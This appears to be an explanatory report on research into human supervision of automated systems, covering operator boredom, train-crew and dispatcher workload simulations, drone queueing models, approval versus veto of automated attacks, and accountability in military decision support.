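People also did worse when the alarm came later. The success rate fell from 92% for the earliest alarm to 58% for the second and 33% for the last. The final drop is partly due to the session ending half an hour after the last alarm, since most people needed longer than that. The second group had at least an hour and a half after its alarm, so Thornburg and colleagues thought the extra hour of waiting had worsened its performance. They recommended fewer distractions and fairly short shifts.

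It is less clear why the distractions did harm. The time people spent in each attention state before the alarm did not predict how well they handled it. Even without phones and books, people in the restricted group often looked around the laboratory instead of attending to the reactor.

The two experiments seem to support opposite advice about distractions. The nuclear study is the stronger evidence on this question because it compared groups with and without distractions, while the drone experiment had no distraction-free condition.

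Distraction may have looked much less harmful in the drone experiment because the tasks differed, though neither study tested this explanation. The drones moved slowly and carried on by themselves, so frequent glances may have been enough. An operator could look over, make a quick decision and return to a conversation, and one who responded late lost some points. The reactor operator had to go from hours of watching to a long, unfamiliar procedure, which began at an unpredictable moment and took sustained concentration until the alarm cleared.

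### Later work on boredom

In *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, Gao went on to model attention in jobs where a person has little to do but must be present because of regulations or the limits of automation. Cummings, Gao and Thornburg reviewed the wider research in *Boredom in the Workplace* (2016), where they identified gaps and offered a framework for the different aspects of boredom in supervisory work.

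Researchers still disagreed about the cause of lapses in vigilance. In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber (2019) cites the 2013 boredom paper as evidence that monotonous drone missions can leave operators bored and distractible, and describes two explanations for these lapses. Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and reduce their sense of control in ways that real workplaces may not. Warm and colleagues argue that automation itself makes lapses more likely, however good the display, because it turns people from active controllers into monitors. Better design could remove much of the problem if Hancock is right, but the problem will grow as machines take over more of the work if Warm and colleagues are right. The four-hour drone experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because everyone used the same display with the same degree of automation.

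## From 2013 to 2026: the findings in military and civilian use

As freight trains became more automated, their crews could face the boredom seen in the four-hour experiments. US law required major railroads to install positive train control, which monitors for unsafe track conditions and brakes the train in an emergency. Railroads were also buying cruise control to save fuel. Together the two systems could act like an autopilot, and many railroads believed they made the second crew member unnecessary. But the Federal Railroad Administration proposed rules in 2016 based on the assumption that a second person in the cab makes trains safer. Cummings had moved to Duke by 2014, and the agency paid her new laboratory to study how automation would change the work of train crews and dispatchers.

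### Train crews

In *Predicting Locomotive Crew Performance in Rail Operations with Human and Automation Assistance*, Nneji, Cummings and Stimpson studied crews with a computer simulation rather than volunteers. They based it on two 2.5-hour rides with engineers (train drivers) on a Canadian railroad with one-person crews. They logged about 50 tasks an hour and interviewed 18 experts.

In the simulation, tasks such as responding to a signal or answering the radio arrive at random times. The engineer handles one at a time while the others wait, as in the lab's wait-time model for drones. An urgent task can interrupt another, and some tasks expire before the engineer gets to them. The simulation represents fatigue by making every task take 1% longer with each hour of the shift.

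According to the observations and expert estimates, an engineer working alone on an ordinary five-hour trip is busy 37% of the time. The figure ranges from 18% to 78% across ten-minute intervals. It exceeds 70% for 20 minutes of the trip and is below 30% for 80 minutes.

To compare crews, Nneji and colleagues gave each ten-minute interval a penalty based on the engineer's utilization, U:

- below 30%: penalty = 1 − 3.33U
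- from 30% to 70%: no penalty
- above 70%: penalty = 3.33U − 2.33

An engineer who is busy for either 15% or 85% of an interval gets a penalty of 0.5. Nneji and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trips for each kind of crew, both in typical conditions and in heavy traffic, when tasks arrived 3.5 times as often. The table shows the average penalties for too much work in heavy traffic and for too little work on typical trips.

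| Help for the engineer | Heavy traffic: too much work | Typical trip: too little work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 10.25 |
| Conductor | 3.21 | 10.96 |
| Automation | 2.71 | 11.06 |
| Both | 2.69 | 11.09 |

Nneji and colleagues concluded that automation can help an engineer more than a conductor can in heavy traffic, but that the same automation could harm the engineer's performance on a typical trip. The second conclusion follows almost directly from the formula, which penalizes utilization below 30%, because automation lowers utilization by taking tasks away from the engineer. Nobody measured whether real engineers drove worse when they had less to do. The 30% threshold rests partly on the lab's boredom research, which had not settled whether performance falls at low workload.

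The differences on typical trips were also small, at most about 8%. The penalty was significantly lower when the engineer worked alone than with any of the three kinds of help, which did not differ significantly from one another. With 1,000 simulated trips per crew, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

The simulated trips also seem to contain more idle time than the observations they were based on. An engineer who was less than 30% busy for eight intervals, but never less than 18% busy, would have a total penalty of at most about 3, not 10. Railroad workers who reviewed the results found them similar to their own experience, but some researchers who had studied workload in cab simulators had expected engineers to be busier.

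### Dispatchers

Nneji and Cummings (2024), in *A Systems-Theoretic Computational Model of Human Performance*, adapted the queueing approach to railroad dispatchers, who decide which trains and repair crews may use each stretch of track. They tested their program, the Simulator of Humans and Automation in Dispatch Operations (SHADO), at the Rio Grande Pacific dispatch centre in Fort Worth, Texas, mostly in 2018. One desk handled 12 short freight railroads, where dispatchers gave permissions by radio and filled in forms, while the other handled a 22-mile commuter line, which the dispatcher controlled by computer. Each desk had its own dispatcher on weekdays, but one person covered both overnight.

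SHADO can include more than one dispatcher and a chief who helps when a dispatcher's utilization exceeds 70%. It also estimates errors, using probabilities that British researchers derived for train drivers, because Nneji and Cummings found little data on dispatchers.

Nneji and Cummings compared SHADO's predictions with six days of records of how long the freight dispatchers spent talking and listening. The simulated and real distributions did not differ significantly on any of the three shifts. They called this strong evidence for the model, but with only six days of data, a real difference could easily go unnoticed. The test also covered only part of the job and took place at the company whose data had supplied the model's inputs. The chief dispatcher judged the predictions for the whole job reasonable.

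The company wanted to know how many more freight railroads one dispatcher could take on. Nneji and Cummings multiplied the number of tasks and reran the simulation. The morning dispatcher had no spare time left at 36 railroads, the afternoon dispatcher at 48 and the overnight dispatcher at 96.

The practical limits are lower, though the report's estimates vary. It first estimates that a dispatcher could handle up to 24 railroads by day and almost 36 overnight. It then suggests adding daytime staff at around 18 railroads and puts the theoretical overnight capacity at 48 or more. All the figures assume that new railroads would create as much work as the existing ones. The overnight figures also leave out the commuter desk, which the same person had to cover.

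Nneji and Cummings also simulated automation at the commuter desk. They had no measurements from Texas, so they used a study of European control centres by Sharples and colleagues. In those centres, dispatchers with automation spent less time directing trains and doing paperwork but more time planning and communicating. SHADO therefore predicted that automation could increase a dispatcher's workload, though not to an unmanageable level. In the train-crew simulation, by contrast, automation completed its tasks almost instantly and created no new ones. Whether automation leaves people bored or busier in these models therefore depends largely on how much work the researchers assume it creates.

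SHADO is available online for other companies to use. Nneji also found that its underlying model could simulate the workload of airline dispatchers for both short- and long-haul flights. Nneji and Cummings wrote about what companies developing driverless vehicles could learn from railroad and airline operations.

### How the Navy and NASA used the earlier work

Other groups were meanwhile using simulators and ideas from the MIT years. In one simulator, RESCHU (Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles), an operator directed several kinds of vehicle on surveillance missions. Joseph DiVita, Robert Morris and Maria Olinda Rodas of the Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Center Pacific adapted it into RESCHU SP, described in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*.

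In the Navy version, one operator defends an oil platform against several attackers at once. Unmanned boats approach unknown vessels and send back pictures, and the operator decides whether each vessel is friendly. Only the underwater vehicles can attack. The operator also steers the boats, underwater vehicles and drones around hazards.

This division of labour means that the human, the software and the vehicles can each cause delays in RESCHU SP, whereas in Cummings and Mitchell's model vehicles wait for a human. An unknown vessel waits for the operator to assign a boat, then for the boat to arrive, then for the operator to look at the picture. If the vessel is hostile, the cycle repeats with an underwater vehicle. Whether more boats or a faster operator would shorten the wait depends on which is causing the delay. The Navy researchers proposed using queueing theory to calculate where such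 delays would arise, but the article gives no results.

NASA made more limited use of the capacity research. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, analysed an experiment in which 12 pilots each supervised 12 simulated food-delivery drones over San Diego. Twice in each 15-minute session, a temporary no-fly zone blocked the routes of two or four drones, and the pilot had to redirect them. In some sessions the computer suggested new routes. Because of Covid restrictions, the pilots spoke their commands to a researcher, who entered them.

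Chandarana and colleagues trained a program to predict from the pilots' actions whether they would rate a session's workload as high or low. It was right about 75% of the time for mental demand and 76% for effort, compared with about 50% for guessing. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers analyzed only ten of the pilots, tried every combination of seven measures, and reported the best.

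The time pilots took to send a drone its first new route was among the best predictors for all the ratings. Chandarana and colleagues took this as a sign that shifting attention to a new problem adds to workload, and noted that it agreed with earlier work by Cummings and Mitchell. They used that work to interpret the result and did not test the capacity formula.

The NASA experiment also doesn't show that one person can safely manage 12 drones. Every pilot had 12, so there was no other fleet size to compare, and at most four drones needed a new route at once. The drones followed separate routes and did not divide the deliveries among themselves the way the OPS-USERS vehicles had divided tasks.

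NASA envisaged several operators working side by side, each controlling a separate fleet. Gao, Cummings and Solovey had compared this arrangement with shared control in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. Forty-eight people worked in pairs to find disaster victims with 24 simulated robots. In half of the pairs, each person controlled 12 robots, and in the other half, both people could control any of the 24.

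In queueing theory, two operators work more efficiently from a shared queue than from separate ones, because whoever is free takes the next task and neither sits idle while the other falls behind. The Humans and Automation Laboratory reported that pairs who shared robots felt less workload and talked more, while pairs who divided them spent more time driving robots by hand. Alerts prompting people to leave a robot they had spent too long on did not affect performance.

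Gao and colleagues then simulated the pairs and found that the model matched the results significantly better when it allowed partners to help each other. They did not recommend sharing in every case, because talking takes time and people differ in ability and effort.

### Approving and vetoing attacks

The Navy's simulated operator had to approve each attack. The Patriot missile system instead used management by exception, firing unless its crew vetoed the launch. The crews who shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003 had only about 15 seconds to veto, and Cummings used their case to argue against management by exception for weapons.

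*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* accepts that management by exception can work in an emergency such as shutting down a reactor, where time is short and the risk is high. Military command is different because the situation is uncertain and people may be pursuing their own ends. Cummings and her co-authors also pointed to laboratory evidence that people often approve a computer's recommendations even when it is unreliable. They were not surprised that crews under combat stress had not used the veto.

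However, requiring approval may not solve the problem. The same paper describes an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues in which armed drones proposed plans and operators could accept them, reject them or submit their own. The operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and at higher levels of automation they attacked more things that were not targets. In MAUVE, the people who fired every weapon themselves made the most wrong strikes, although there were few in total. The evidence for preferring consent to a veto is therefore weak, even though the Patriot case shows that a short veto period can give little protection.

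This question came up again in September 2026 at a congressional hearing on military AI, though the hearing had no documented link to Cummings's work. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, doubted whether someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to prevent harm. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told lawmakers.

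### The moral buffer

Cummings also worried that automation would make people feel less responsible for the harm they approved, an effect she called a "moral buffer" in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). A weapon operator may be more than a thousand miles from the target and use a display that resembles a video game. If the computer also recommends the attack, the operator may come to see the decision as the computer's.

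Cummings drew her evidence from other settings. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an authority figure told people to give someone electric shocks, which were fake. She reports that 70% refused when they could see the victim, compared with 35% when they could not. In another study, computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors.

One of Cummings's examples was a military planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thought the dog could make planning an attack feel less serious. Another was APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only as advice, but a doctor who relied on it could say that the computer had decided to turn off life support.

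Cummings suggested involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people in groups tend to feel less responsible. She also cited an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people in a flight simulator made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to justify their performance.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any gap in accountability comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. A military that assigns responsibility clearly can still hold a commander to account, whatever the computer recommended. The chapter also warns against treating a machine's output as "moral insulation", which is close to Cummings's concern. She too expected accountability to come mainly from organisations and their policies. The two accounts are compatible because an institution can hold people responsible even when they do not feel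 responsible.

Cummings's claim that the interface itself causes the change is the weaker part of her argument. She did not test weapon operators with different displays. Milgram's experiments show that distance can matter, but his participants were obeying a person's orders. A drone's camera may also weaken the buffer by showing an operator the target more closely than a bomber crew would see it.

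### Drone wingmen in 2026

The original question of how many vehicles one person can supervise is still open for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force has ordered two designs into production and wants at least 500 drones by 2032. F-22 pilots will be the first to direct them from the air.

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said that operators already faced an overwhelming mental load. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports his warning that connecting all the sensors could drown people in data. He wanted displays that would reduce a complex battle to fairly simple decisions. His remarks described a design problem rather than experimental results, and there is no documented link between the CCA program and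 Cummings's laboratories.

The Air Force has not made clear how many drones each pilot will direct. Proposals have ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter. Three is within the range of two to four that Cummings, Nehme and Crandall found best for a simulated strike mission with independent drones. Eight is well above that range. In the earlier comparison of studies, people handled that many only when the vehicles did much more without approval.

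A pilot might manage eight drones more easily if they coordinated as a group, since the pilot could give them all one instruction. The lab's experiments with coordinated vehicles do not settle this, because each operator in OPS-USERS had only four vehicles. The operators also sat at desks and had no aircraft of their own to fly, so the lab's estimates may be too high for a fighter pilot.
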